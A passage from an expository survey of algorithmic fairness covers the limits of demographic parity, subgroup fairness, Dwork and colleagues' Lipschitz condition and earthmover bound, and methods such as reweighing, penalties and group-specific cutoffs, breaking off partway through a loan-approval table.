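In the first, which they call reduced utility, a minority group steers its most talented students toward science and engineering and its less talented students toward finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organization that knows only the majority's pattern looks for talent among people who studied economics. Suppose each group has 100 graduates, 20 of them very talented, and the organization hires the ten best economists from each group. The hiring satisfies parity perfectly, but all ten hires from the majority are very talented and none from the minority are, because the minority's very talented graduates are all engineers.

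A rule that the organization must hire the best-qualified people within each group would not help, because the organization already does so by its own standard, which is wrong for one of the groups. To correct this, it has to interpret the same degree differently depending on who holds it, as Hunter and Schmidt's unqualified individualist would recommend. Dwork et al. point out that the mistake comes from ignoring group membership. A test for equal opportunity would also detect the problem, since the organization hires half of the talented majority graduates and none of the talented minority graduates. But somebody would first have to measure the talent of engineers whom the organization never considered.

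The second example is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm selects unqualified members of a group so that it can later point to their poor record. Cole's pool shows how much room parity leaves for this. The college must admit 20 of the 100 minority applicants, but it can choose any 20. About 12 will succeed if it takes the highest scorers, about six if it draws names at random, and about two if it takes the lowest scorers. The three policies have identical selection rates, so an auditor who sees only decisions and group memberships cannot tell them apart.

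Malice of this kind may be rare, and Dwork et al. admit that the strategy makes no sense for the firm. They also describe a milder version, in which firms make sure to interview enough minority candidates because auditors count interviews, but take less care to invite the strongest ones. Their only source is a private communication, which is weak evidence of how often this happens. But carelessness is enough to produce the effect. A lender with few records of past minority borrowers may select almost at random within that group, and more of the borrowers it selects from the group will then default.

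A rule that the college must admit each group's applicants in order of score would prevent this, because it would have to take the top 20 minority applicants. The quota model that Cole described already includes this rule, so the second example is an objection to parity by itself but hardly to quotas as testers understood them. If the score ranks one group's applicants inaccurately, however, the problem in the first example returns. Dwork et al. preferred a more general remedy, the Lipschitz condition, which limits how differently a procedure may treat two similar people.

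In the third example, subset targeting, a company shows an advertisement to members of a group who are likely to want the product, and to an equal share of everyone else, chosen because they are very unlikely to want it. Suppose the advertisement reaches 100 of 1,000 people in the group and 100 of 1,000 outside it, and that 30 of the first hundred click but only one of the second. Exposure satisfies parity exactly, but 30 of the 31 people who click belong to the group, so a click is strong evidence of membership. If the advertisement is for a good job or a cheap loan, the targeting also keeps it from nearly everyone outside the group who would have wanted it.

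The natural fix is to require equal exposure among people who would be interested. This has the same structure as equal opportunity, with interest in place of success. It is hard to enforce because the company knows far more about people's interests than any auditor does and could describe them to its own advantage.

Dwork et al. also list six discriminatory practices in an appendix, and parity guards against them better than one might expect from the three examples. Four of the six normally lower a group's selection rate: open discrimination, discrimination through redundant encodings, redlining (refusing services to certain neighborhoods, usually because of who lives there), and dropping any other segment of customers in which the group is over-represented. A bank that used these practices could satisfy parity only by approving more of the group's applicants elsewhere, for example by refusing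 loans in one Black neighborhood and lending more freely to Black applicants in another.

The remaining two practices are the self-fulfilling prophecy and what "Fairness Through Awareness" calls reverse tokenism. In reverse tokenism, a bank rejects one obviously well-qualified applicant from outside the group so that it can point to that person when members of the group complain. One rejection barely changes a selection rate, so parity gives almost no protection against it.

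### Hiding HIV status from an advertiser

Later in the paper, Dwork et al. ask whether parity can keep sensitive information from an advertiser. Their example is people with HIV, only some of whom have AIDS. If HIV-positive people are a protected group, parity stops an advertiser from singling them out as a group, but not from singling out those who have AIDS.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are HIV-positive, and that five of those 100 have AIDS. The advertising network puts all five people with AIDS into category B, along with 495 of the 9,900 HIV-negative people. Parity holds exactly, because B contains 5% of the HIV-positive people and 5% of the HIV-negative people. Being in B doesn't indicate whether someone is HIV-positive, since 1% of the people in B are, the same as in the whole population. But a person in B is 20 times as likely as average to have AIDS, and nobody outside B has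 it.

The advertiser can now refuse to do business with anyone in category B. It then excludes every person with AIDS and loses only 5% of its HIV-negative customers. An advertiser that instead wants to reach people with AIDS can use the same trick, showing them an advertisement and leaving out other HIV-positive people until the rates match.

Adding people with AIDS to the list of protected groups would block this scheme, because category B contains all of them and only about 5% of everyone else. This works as long as whoever writes the list anticipates which subset the advertiser wants to target. An advertiser could switch to people who take a particular drug, or to some other unprotected subset. Dwork et al. conclude that parity is a poor way to hide sensitive information in targeted advertising. They leave open whether the Lipschitz condition would do better.

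### Parity for many overlapping subgroups

Both advertising cases arise because parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets. When the subsets are demographic, a regulator can at least list them. In the earlier example, a procedure that accepted all the Black men, all the white women and nobody else had parity by race and by sex, but not for Black women. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party, and proposed requiring parity across a very large number of subgroups at once.

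*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes that parity across all combinations of attributes guarantees parity on each attribute taken separately. The selection rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, and likewise for men. If all of those rates are equal, the averages must be equal too. Parity on each attribute separately does not, however, guarantee parity across all combinations.

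A procedure that selects some people and rejects others cannot satisfy parity for every subset of people, because those it rejects are themselves a subset with a selection rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore require parity only for subgroups that a reasonably simple rule can define using protected attributes, such as "women over 60 with a disability". Their proposal does not fix the original case of subset targeting, because the company in that case chose people by their interests rather than by protected attributes.

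They also weight each subgroup by its size. Let p be a subgroup's share of the population. Their measure is p times the gap between the subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate, and it must not exceed a tolerance γ for any subgroup on the list. If s is the subgroup's selection rate and t is everyone else's, the overall rate is ps + (1 − p)t, so the measure works out as

p × |s − [ps + (1 − p)t]| = p(1 − p)|s − t|.

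This is the size of the covariance between subgroup membership and the decision. Kearns and colleagues do not present it this way, but they require the decision to have almost no covariance with membership in any subgroup on the list. Darlington's fourth equation has the same form, but it uses a single group variable instead of a list of subgroups and a test score instead of the decision.

In the example with Black men and white women, each of the four combinations is a quarter of the population and the overall selection rate is 50%. Black women have a selection rate of zero, so their weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. The weighted gap for women as a whole is zero.

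Checking the requirement is hard because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d subgroups, one for each combination, which is 256 for eight attributes and more than a million for 20. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to the well-known machine learning problem of predicting labels slightly better than chance with a simple rule, where the labels are the procedure's own decisions.

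The example shows why the two problems are connected. Someone who knows only an applicant's race, or only their sex, can predict the decision no better than a coin toss. Someone who knows both can be right 75% of the time by predicting rejection for Black women and acceptance for everyone else. If a simple rule predicts the decisions, it can be used to find a subgroup with a large gap, and if no simple rule predicts them, no subgroup on the list has a large gap.

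Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always solve this prediction problem in a reasonable time, even when the subgroups are simple combinations of attributes. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to find and correct gaps in false positive rates in a U.S. community crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. For the handful of attributes that the law usually protects, an auditor can have a computer check every combination.

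This kind of gerrymandering can arise unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods of making classifiers fairer often met the requirement for each attribute separately but left large gaps between combinations of attributes. This is to be expected when a method corrects only the gaps it measures.

### Small subgroups

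Weighting by size can hide large disparities for small minorities. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and a procedure rejects everyone in it while accepting half of the population overall. The weighted gap is 0.005, the same as for a group that makes up half the population and has an acceptance rate one percentage point below the overall rate. A tolerance of 0.01 would allow both, though few people would consider them equally serious.

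Kearns and colleagues chose the weights for a statistical reason. With them, an auditor can estimate the weighted gaps for all 2^d groups at once from a dataset whose size needs to grow only in proportion to d, because a group too small to measure well also has too little weight to affect the result much. Without the weights, the auditor would need enough people in every group to measure its gap well.

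According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), some researchers instead compare the ratios of subgroups' selection rates. A small subgroup then counts as much as a large one, but its rate may be based on very few people. To stabilize the estimates, one such measure in effect adds imaginary cases to every subgroup. If a subgroup has two members and the procedure selects neither, adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection raises its rate from zero to 25%. When there are many attributes and most subgroups are tiny, the measure mainly reflects how many imaginary cases the researcher added.

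The same paper describes a newer measure, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, which finds the subgroup whose share of one population differs most from its share of another. An auditor could use it to compare the people a procedure accepts with the people it rejects. In the example, Black women make up none of the accepted people and half of the rejected, a discrepancy of 0.5. Here the measure equals the weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues divided by d(1 − d), where d is now the overall selection rate. That divisor is the same for every subgroup, so the two measures always identify the same worst-treated subgroup, and both give little weight to small subgroups.

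Grazioso and colleagues, who list every combination of attributes explicitly, acknowledge that many combinations contain too few people for reliable rates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) quantifies this problem. In one version of a standard dataset on American incomes, with 4,522 people in the training data, combining up to four attributes gives 228 subgroups with an average of about 20 members. If a procedure selects half of such a subgroup, the margin of error on that rate is about 22 percentage points, so a real gap of 15 points would be indistinguishable from chance.

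The paper therefore counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. If a subgroup's selection rate is 30 points below everyone else's, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 8 to 52 points, the subgroup's "significant excess" is 8 points. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. An auditor can average these figures over all subgroups to get a single score for the procedure.

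Ignoring the uncertainty can make a classifier's predictions much worse. In a German credit dataset with 500 people in the training data and 32 subgroups, almost no gap in equal opportunity was statistically significant. When the researchers nevertheless penalized a classifier heavily for every gap it showed, its prediction error (measured as log loss) rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as that of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. The penalty removed nearly all of the classifier's predictive value to correct differences that might not have existed.

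The score can overstate or understate disparities. The published version does not adjust for the number of subgroups it tests, so with 228 subgroups and 95% intervals, about 11 would show an excess by chance even if the procedure treated everybody equally. A zero can mean that either the gap or the subgroup is small, and the paper acknowledges that its method will leave a real gap uncorrected if there is not enough data to establish it. A company could also lower its score by collecting less data or by dividing people into subgroups so small that no gap is significant. Auditors should therefore report the size of each subgroup along with the score.

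## When treating similar people similarly produces parity

A college can satisfy demographic parity and still choose badly within each group. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed a rule about individuals, under which people who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances of each result. Guion's 1966 definition had compared people with equal chances of success, while the new rule also covers people who are only nearly alike.

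To apply it, someone has to supply a distance d(x, y) between every two people x and y. The distance depends on the task. It is 0 for two people whom the procedure must treat identically, and 1 for two people whom it may treat in completely different ways. A classifier M then gives each person a probability of each result, and it satisfies the Lipschitz condition if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every two people x and y.

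Here D is the statistical distance from Definition 3.1, applied to two people instead of two groups. For a yes-or-no decision it is the difference between their chances of selection. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance, the other's chance must lie between 50% and 70%.

An ordinary cutoff violates this condition. Under the common cutoff of 0.71 in Cole's pool, an applicant who scores 0.72 is certain to get in and one who scores 0.70 is certain not to. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if people's features vary continuously without gaps, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition without using chance accept everybody or reject everybody. A selective college that wants to satisfy the condition has to run a weighted lottery.

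### The fairness linear program

Many classifiers satisfy the Lipschitz condition for a given distance, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues let the decision maker choose among them. The decision maker states a loss L(x, a) for giving person x the result a, and a computer finds the classifier with the lowest expected loss. For a yes-or-no decision, let p_x be the chance of selecting x. The problem is to minimize

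Σ [p_x L(x, 1) + (1 − p_x) L(x, 0)]

subject to p_x − p_y ≤ d(x, y) for every ordered pair of people, with every p_x between 0 and 1.

This is a linear program because the unknowns p_x appear only in weighted sums. Computers can solve even large linear programs efficiently. Cole's 500 applicants give 500 unknowns and 249,500 limits on pairs. Fixing the number of places at 100 adds one linear equation, which requires the chances to sum to 100. With more than two possible results, each combination of person and result has its own unknown, and the program is still linear.

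Suppose the distance between two applicants in Cole's pool is half the difference in their scores, up to a maximum of 1. A college that wants the best average outcome from its 100 places then rejects everyone who scores below −0.16 and admits everyone who scores above 1.84. Between those scores, the chance of admission rises in a straight line.

| Rule | Minority selected | Majority selected | Average outcome of those admitted |
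|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff | 4.4% | 23.9% | 0.65 |
| Lipschitz condition | 5.6% | 23.6% | 0.55 |
| Demographic parity | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |

With this distance, the college loses more under the Lipschitz condition than under parity, and nearly all of the gap remains. A distance that permits sharper distinctions would reduce the loss, but it would bring the college even closer to the common cutoff.

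The condition protects against some of the abuses that parity allows. A firm that selected unqualified members of one group to set up a self-fulfilling prophecy would have to give similarly unqualified people from every other group nearly the same chance of selection.

For online advertising, Dwork and colleagues propose that the advertising network, which holds the data, apply the condition when it sorts visitors into categories. A bank could then offer each category whatever credit card it liked. As long as the bank sees only the category, its offers also satisfy the condition, so nobody has to trust the bank to apply it.

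### Earthmover distance

Whether the Lipschitz condition also produces parity depends on how far apart the two groups are. Imagine that the members of group S are a pile of earth spread over various positions, and that somebody has to rearrange the pile into the shape of group T. Moving a share h of the earth over a distance d costs h × d. The earthmover distance between S and T is the cost of the cheapest plan:

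minimum of Σ h(x, y) d(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the share moved from x to y, the shares leaving each position add up to what S has there, and the shares arriving add up to what T has there.

By Theorem 3.3, if d is a metric (which means, among other things, that the distance between two people is never more than the sum of their distances to a third), no Lipschitz classifier can produce a gap in selection rates larger than the earthmover distance between the two groups. If it is also true that no two people are more than 1 apart, some Lipschitz classifier produces a gap of exactly that size.

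For example, place everyone at one of two positions, 0 or 0.5, and let the distance between two people be the difference in their positions:

| | At position 0 | At position 0.5 | Selection rate if chance equals position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group S | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Group T | 30% | 70% | 35% |

Turning S into T requires moving 30% of the group from 0 to 0.5, so the distance between S and T is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Selecting each person with a probability equal to their position satisfies the Lipschitz condition and gives a gap of 0.15. No Lipschitz rule can produce a larger gap, because the gap is 0.3 × (p₁ − p₀), where p₀ and p₁ are the selection probabilities at 0 and 0.5, and the condition keeps p₁ − p₀ at or below 0.5.

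Half of the proof is a simple pairing argument. Any plan for moving S onto T pairs members of S with members of T. The selection chances of the two people in each pair differ by no more than the distance between them, so the average chances of the two groups differ by no more than the average distance between pair members. This holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance.

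The other half uses duality. Every linear program has a dual, and when solutions exist the two have the same optimal value. Here, one program maximizes the gap over the possible selection probabilities, and its dual minimizes the total work of moving the earth. The two match exactly only if the first program omits the rule that a probability cannot exceed 1. Omitting it makes no difference when all distances are at most 1, because subtracting a constant from everyone's number, so that the lowest becomes 0, leaves the gap unchanged and ensures that the highest is at most 1.

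The limit on distances matters because two selection rates can never differ by more than 1. Without it, if everyone in S were at 0 and everyone in T at 3, the earthmover distance would be 3.

An auditor can use the theorem before anyone builds a classifier. If the earthmover distance between two groups is 0.03, every Lipschitz classifier will satisfy parity to within three percentage points, regardless of the decision maker's goals. A large distance is less informative, because it gives only the worst case. In Cole's pool, with the distance used above, the earthmover distance is about 0.33, but the college that filled 100 places had a gap of 0.18.

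Dwork and colleagues also consider measuring differences in treatment with their second distance, which uses ratios. The earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap under this stricter version, but the largest possible gap may be smaller. In the two-position example, it is about 0.07, half the earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues left an exact formula for this version as an open question.

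### Fair affirmative action

When two groups are far apart, the Lipschitz condition does little to bring about parity. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with advertisements for loans. In a population of 1,000, their proportions give the following numbers:

| | Lower credit | Higher credit |
|---|---|---|
| Group S | 90 | 10 |
| Group T | 90 | 810 |

The distance between people in the same column is very small, and the distance between people in different columns is very large. A bank offers two loans and advertises the one with better terms to people with higher credit. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition and seems reasonable, since those people are better able to repay. But only 10% of S see the better offer, compared with 90% of T.

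A bank that wants to avoid members of S can exploit this by replacing the worse offer with a hostile message that drives customers away. It then loses 90% of S but only 10% of T. The Lipschitz condition does not prevent this tactic, because everyone with lower credit sees the same message.

Adding parity to the Lipschitz condition causes a different problem. Let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of seeing the better offer in the two columns. The rate is 0.9p₀ + 0.1p₁ for S and 0.1p₀ + 0.9p₁ for T, a difference of 0.8(p₁ − p₀). The rates are equal only if p₀ = p₁, so the bank has to ignore credit, the information it cares about, and either show everyone the same offer or hold the same lottery for everyone.

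Dwork and colleagues therefore keep parity and relax the Lipschitz condition between the groups. They call the result "fair affirmative action", and it has two steps:

1. Match each member of S with one or more members of T, at the least total distance, so that S as a whole is spread evenly over T. Members of S who are close together must have similar matches.
2. Solve the fairness linear program for T alone. Each member of S then receives the treatment of their match, or a weighted mixture if they have several.

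In the second step, the loss for each member of T includes the loss from the members of S who will share that person's treatment. The bank therefore considers both groups, although it makes decisions directly only for T.

In the loan example, the ten members of S with higher credit match people in T with higher credit. The other 90 have to cover the rest of T, so each has a one-in-nine chance of matching someone with lower credit and an eight-in-nine chance of matching someone with higher credit. If the bank still shows the better offer to everyone in T with higher credit and to nobody in T with lower credit, 90% of each group sees it.

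The method guarantees parity, within the tolerance the user allows in the matching, and similar treatment for similar people in the same group, but it may treat similar people in different groups differently. In the example, a member of S with lower credit has an 89% chance of seeing the better offer, while a member of T with the same credit has no chance of seeing it.

The method's largest violation of the Lipschitz condition between a member of S and anyone in T, averaged over S, cannot exceed the average distance between matches. If the two columns are 1 apart, the average distance and the average violation in the example are both 0.8. The limit therefore allows large violations when groups are far apart, which is the case the method was designed for.

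One could instead impose parity and drop the Lipschitz condition between the groups. But then a bank could favor the members of S with the worst credit, as long as it treated similar members of S similarly. Matching members of S to members of T at the least distance discourages this, because it pairs creditworthy members of S with creditworthy members of T where possible.

In Cole's pool, a simple matching of this kind pairs each minority applicant with a majority applicant who scores one point higher. The two are at the same percentile of their respective groups. Treating them alike produces parity and preserves all the distances within the minority. This is race-norming with a weighted lottery in place of the cutoff, and American employers are not allowed to do it with test scores. The published method would make the pairing slightly less exact, because it requires applicants with nearly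 equal scores to have overlapping sets of matches.

Dwork and colleagues also mention changing the distance until the groups are close. They connect this with the view that present qualifications do not fully reflect the potential of people who have had fewer resources. On that view, one of the strongest members of S is similar to one of the strongest members of T, even if their scores differ. The Lipschitz condition can then produce parity without an exception for comparisons between groups.

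### Where the distance comes from

The most common objection to this approach is that nobody knows the right distance. Ben-David and colleagues write that it "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions to whoever chooses the distance. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks this difficulty has held back practical use, and it seems to persist. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) still describes individual fairness as underrepresented in real deployments compared with group criteria.

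Dwork and colleagues anticipated the objection and called the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They replied that institutions already use distances without admitting it. A credit score implies that two borrowers with the same number are alike, and a college that combines grades and test scores makes a similar judgment. They wanted such measures to be public, so that people could criticize and improve them, and expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to propose many of them. They saw the distance as society's best current approximation.

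The argument for making the distance public is persuasive even if the distance is imperfect. It is a weaker answer to the objection, because Dwork et al. also concede that machine learning is most useful for comparing people within the same group, and that comparisons between groups may need human insight. The earthmover distance between S and T depends on these between-group comparisons.

Fleisher (2021) argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that choosing the distance requires first deciding what is fair. Suppose a college adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores because they have had less access to test preparation. Under its distance, a Black applicant with 1250 is close to a white applicant with 1400. Another college uses race because racism on its campus makes Black students less likely to succeed there. Each college can construct a distance under which it satisfies the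 Lipschitz condition, and the condition does not favor the first over the second.

This seems right, and it means that the condition cannot be a complete definition of fairness. Fleisher adds that a college could satisfy it by rejecting every applicant. That college would also have parity. A further objection is that some values have no common scale, so no single number can express how similar two people are. But any college that ranks its applicants faces that difficulty, with or without the Lipschitz condition.

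A computer might learn the distance from data by counting two people as similar if they match on the features that best predict the outcome. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, sees a regress here, since the program that picks the features is itself a predictive algorithm and may be unfair. Equally accurate programs can also pick different features and so give different distances. Eva prefers a group criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 31% and 50%, as in Cole's pool, average predicted chances of success would have to differ by 19 points, so this criterion would not produce parity.

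Another approach is to ask people. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, collect answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to person j or to person k?", which are easier for experts than giving a number. Earlier work by Ilvento had used such questions too, but needed some numerical answers as well and assumed that the experts never made mistakes. Olson and colleagues allow mistakes, which become rarer as the right answer becomes more obvious. The probability that an expert names k as the closer person is

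exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

If the squared distances to j and k are 2 and 1, the expert correctly names k about 73% of the time. The method assumes the true distance is a weighted combination of differences in people's recorded features, and chooses the weights that make the experts' answers most likely. Olson and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the estimated weights approach the true weights as the number of people grows.

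The guarantee requires many answers because it assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible questions. Cole's 500 applicants form about 124 million ordered triples, so even 1% would be more than a million questions. The method may work with fewer in practice.

The more serious limitation is that the method doesn't remove a prejudice that most of the experts share. It recovers the distance behind their judgments, and only random mistakes average out. Fleisher had raised this problem for earlier methods that relied on human judges, and recommended checking the results with group criteria such as parity, which can reveal a bias that nobody noticed in individual comparisons.

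Ben-David and colleagues observe that two people are enough to prove a violation of the Lipschitz condition. A rejected applicant can point to one similar person who had a much better chance, whereas evidence of unequal selection rates requires records of many people. The applicant would still need to know the distance between the two of them and each one's probability of selection, and a single lottery result does not reveal a probability.

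### Combining individual fairness with parity

Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a short argument that the two requirements conflict. If a score is not independent of group membership, making it independent requires an adjustment that depends on the group, so at least two people with the same original score end up with different results. If the distance between people depends only on the original score, those two are at distance 0, and the Lipschitz condition requires their results to be identical.

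Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, proved a stronger version for the most accurate adjustment, which minimizes the average squared change in predictions. Unless the predictions already satisfy parity, this adjustment violates the Lipschitz condition, even with every distance multiplied by a large constant. Any partial adjustment along the best trade-off between accuracy and parity also violates it. Adding random noise that averages zero does not help, because the two people's expected results still differ.

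This is consistent with Theorem 3.3. Xu and Strohmer deliberately exclude classifiers that achieve both kinds of fairness by discarding information, such as a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance. They also measure similarity by the prediction alone, whereas Dwork and colleagues allow a distance that takes group membership into account.

Xu and Strohmer found that predictions can get closer to parity under a looser condition, which requires only that people whose predictions are within ε of each other receive adjusted predictions within δ. Suppose two equally large groups have predictions with the same spread but averages that differ by 0.5, the same difference as in Cole's pool. The best adjustment raises the lower group's predictions by 0.25 and lowers the higher group's by 0.25. Two people from different groups who started with equal predictions end up 0.5 apart, so full parity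 is possible if δ exceeds ε by slightly more than 0.5. If δ may exceed ε by only about half that amount, the institution can make half the adjustment and close half of the gap.

Others have followed Dwork and colleagues in asking for similar treatment only within groups. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) studies a common way to achieve equalized odds, in which a lender gives the same chance of approval to everyone in a group whose credit score falls between two cutoffs. In the paper's example, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the applicant with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance of a loan.

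They replaced the steps with smooth curves that keep equalized odds and limit how quickly the chance can change with the score. But they treated applicants of different races as dissimilar, so they did not compare applicants across races. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) likewise looks for a separate randomized classifier for each group. It relaxes parity where necessary, because exact parity can leave no solution.

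Whether parity conflicts in principle with treating similar people similarly depends on how one compares people from different groups. Xu and Strohmer distinguish absolute similarity, which compares people's positions in the whole population, from relative similarity, which compares their positions within their own groups. The most accurate adjustment for parity treats two people alike if they are at the same percentile of their groups, so it satisfies relative similarity but violates absolute similarity.

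Binns argues that individual and group fairness can express the same moral concerns, and that the conflict between them comes from unstated assumptions about why the groups differ. If men have better qualifications on paper because women faced unfair obstacles, a man and a woman with equal qualifications may not be equally deserving, and an employer can treat them differently without being inconsistent. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) develops a similar idea using a hypothetical world in which the protected attribute has no unfair effects. Predictions based on people's features in that world satisfy parity without conflicting with individual fairness.

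Binns seems right that nobody has to choose between two incompatible principles. But an employer who accepts this still has to decide how much of the difference in qualifications comes from unfair obstacles, and cannot tell this from the qualifications alone.

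## Methods that make a classifier satisfy parity

An institution that wants its classifier to select groups at equal rates cannot rely on deleting the group variable from the data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested this on census records. In Dutch data, deleting sex cut the gap between men's and women's predicted rates of holding a prestigious job from 35 to 18 percentage points. In American income data, the gap hardly changed, from 16.5 to 16.7 points. One of the remaining columns in the American data still revealed many people's sex, because it recorded whether they were a husband or a wife.

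Making a classifier satisfy parity usually requires the group variable at some stage. An institution can use it to change the training data, change the training procedure, or adjust the trained model's output.

### Reweighing the training data

A classifier learns from past cases, each with a label such as "hired" or "rejected". Reweighing makes some cases count for more than others. Kamiran and Calders give a case in group a with label y the weight

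w(a, y) = P(A = a) P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of cases that would have this group and label if the two were independent. The denominator is the share that actually has them. In their example, an employer hired four of five men and two of five women:

| | Cases | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 3 |
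| Men rejected | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Women hired | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, hired people make up three fifths of each group, so the weighted data satisfy parity exactly.

A classifier trained on the weighted data may still violate parity. In the example, the employer hired all four applicants for board positions (three men and a woman) and rejected all three applicants for education jobs, who were women. In healthcare it hired a man and a woman and rejected a man. Consider a classifier that sees only the type of job and predicts whichever label has more total weight. For healthcare, "hired" has a weight of 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25 and "rejected" has 2, so the classifier predicts hiring. Overall, it selects all five men and two of the five women, a gap of 60 percentage points, compared with 40 in the employer's own decisions.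 It would have made the same predictions without the weights.

The weights remove the association between sex and label, but the classifier uses job type, which is still associated with both. Kamiran and Calders claimed only that training on such data was likely to make predictions fairer, and their tests support this. In the American income data, a variant that duplicates or drops borderline cases instead of weighting them reduced a decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points and its accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%.

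Balancing the labels also cannot show whether they were correct. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data seemed to produce parity by the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### Penalties and constraints during training

Training ordinarily means looking for the model with the lowest average error on past cases. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, set out two ways to bring fairness into that search. A penalty method minimizes

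error + λ × unfairness,

where a larger λ gives more importance to fairness. A constraint method minimizes the error among models whose unfairness does not exceed a tolerance τ.

Cole's pool shows how a penalty works. Suppose a college predicts each applicant's outcome and measures error by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The best prediction is 0.5X, and the two groups' average predictions differ by 0.5. Let the penalty be λ times the square of this gap, g, and let the model use group membership. The cheapest way to shrink the gap to g is to raise every minority prediction by 0.8(0.5 − g) and lower every majority prediction by 0.2(0.5 − g), which adds 0.16(0.5 − g)² to the average squared error. The sum of this and λg² is smallest when

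g = 0.08 / (0.16 + λ).

Setting λ at 0.16 halves the gap, and setting it at 1.44 leaves a gap of 0.05. No finite λ removes the gap completely. These values can't be guessed without knowing the pool, so in practice an institution has to try several. A tolerance is easier to explain to an outsider because it is simply the largest gap permitted.

Removing the whole gap raises the average squared error from 0.75 to 0.79. Removing half of it raises the error only to 0.76, a quarter of the full increase. An institution that can accept approximate parity may therefore avoid most of the added error. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) extends this kind of tolerance to the groups' whole distributions of predictions, letting the user choose how far apart they may be.

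A gap in selection rates is hard to penalize directly because most training methods improve a model in small steps, following the slope of whatever they minimize. A very small step usually moves nobody across the cutoff, so the selection rates stay the same and the slope of the gap is zero. Programmers therefore use a smooth substitute for the gap, as *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) does in its experiments.

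A common substitute is the gap in average scores. With two groups, penalizing this gap amounts to penalizing departures from Darlington's zero-correlation criterion. Under either one, groups with equal average scores can still have unequal selection rates.

Some methods constrain the classifier's decisions directly. Exponentiated gradient treats training as a game in which one player chooses a classifier to reduce error and the other raises the penalty for any gap above the tolerance. Grid search trains a classifier for each of many fixed penalties, and the user chooses among them.

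### Representations that hide group membership

In 2013 Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed replacing each person's features with probabilities of belonging to a few prototypes learned from the data. The prototypes must help predict the label and reconstruct the original features. Each prototype must also have the same average probability in both groups.

If M_k(x) is person x's probability for prototype k, and w_k is the prediction attached to that prototype, the person's score is

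Σ w_k M_k(x).

A group's average score depends only on its average probabilities, so groups with equal average probabilities have equal average scores. They may still have different selection rates at a particular cutoff.

Later methods use an adversary, a second program that predicts a person's group. Narla describes a version, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2018, in which the adversary receives the predictor's output and the predictor is penalized whenever the adversary is correct. The output would satisfy parity if it gave no possible adversary any information about group membership.

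One adversary's failure to predict group membership from a classifier's scores is much weaker evidence of parity than the failure of every possible adversary. For example, an adversary that compares only average scores would not detect a difference in the spread of two groups' scores.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight methods on four datasets and found that Zemel's method often brought the gap in selection rates near zero while substantially reducing accuracy. On some runs it changed the data so much that only one label remained, and no classifier could be trained. Most of their tests used synthetic records with noise added to protect privacy, which may have made such failures more common.

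### Separate cutoffs for each group

An institution that already has a scoring model can apply a different cutoff to each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) credits Hardt and colleagues with showing that the best rule under parity always takes this form. When higher scores mean better prospects, the reason is that, at a fixed selection rate, the institution does best by taking the highest scorers in each group, which requires one cutoff per group.

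Suppose Cole's 500 applicants want loans, the lender has no limit on the number it can approve, and "success" means repayment. A lender that wants as many correct decisions as possible approves everyone with at least an even chance of repaying, which means everyone who scores above 0. Under parity it has to choose one approval rate for both groups. The best choice is about 42%:

| | Minority approved | Majority approved | Correct, minority | Correct, majority | Correct, all |
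|---|---|---|---|---|---|
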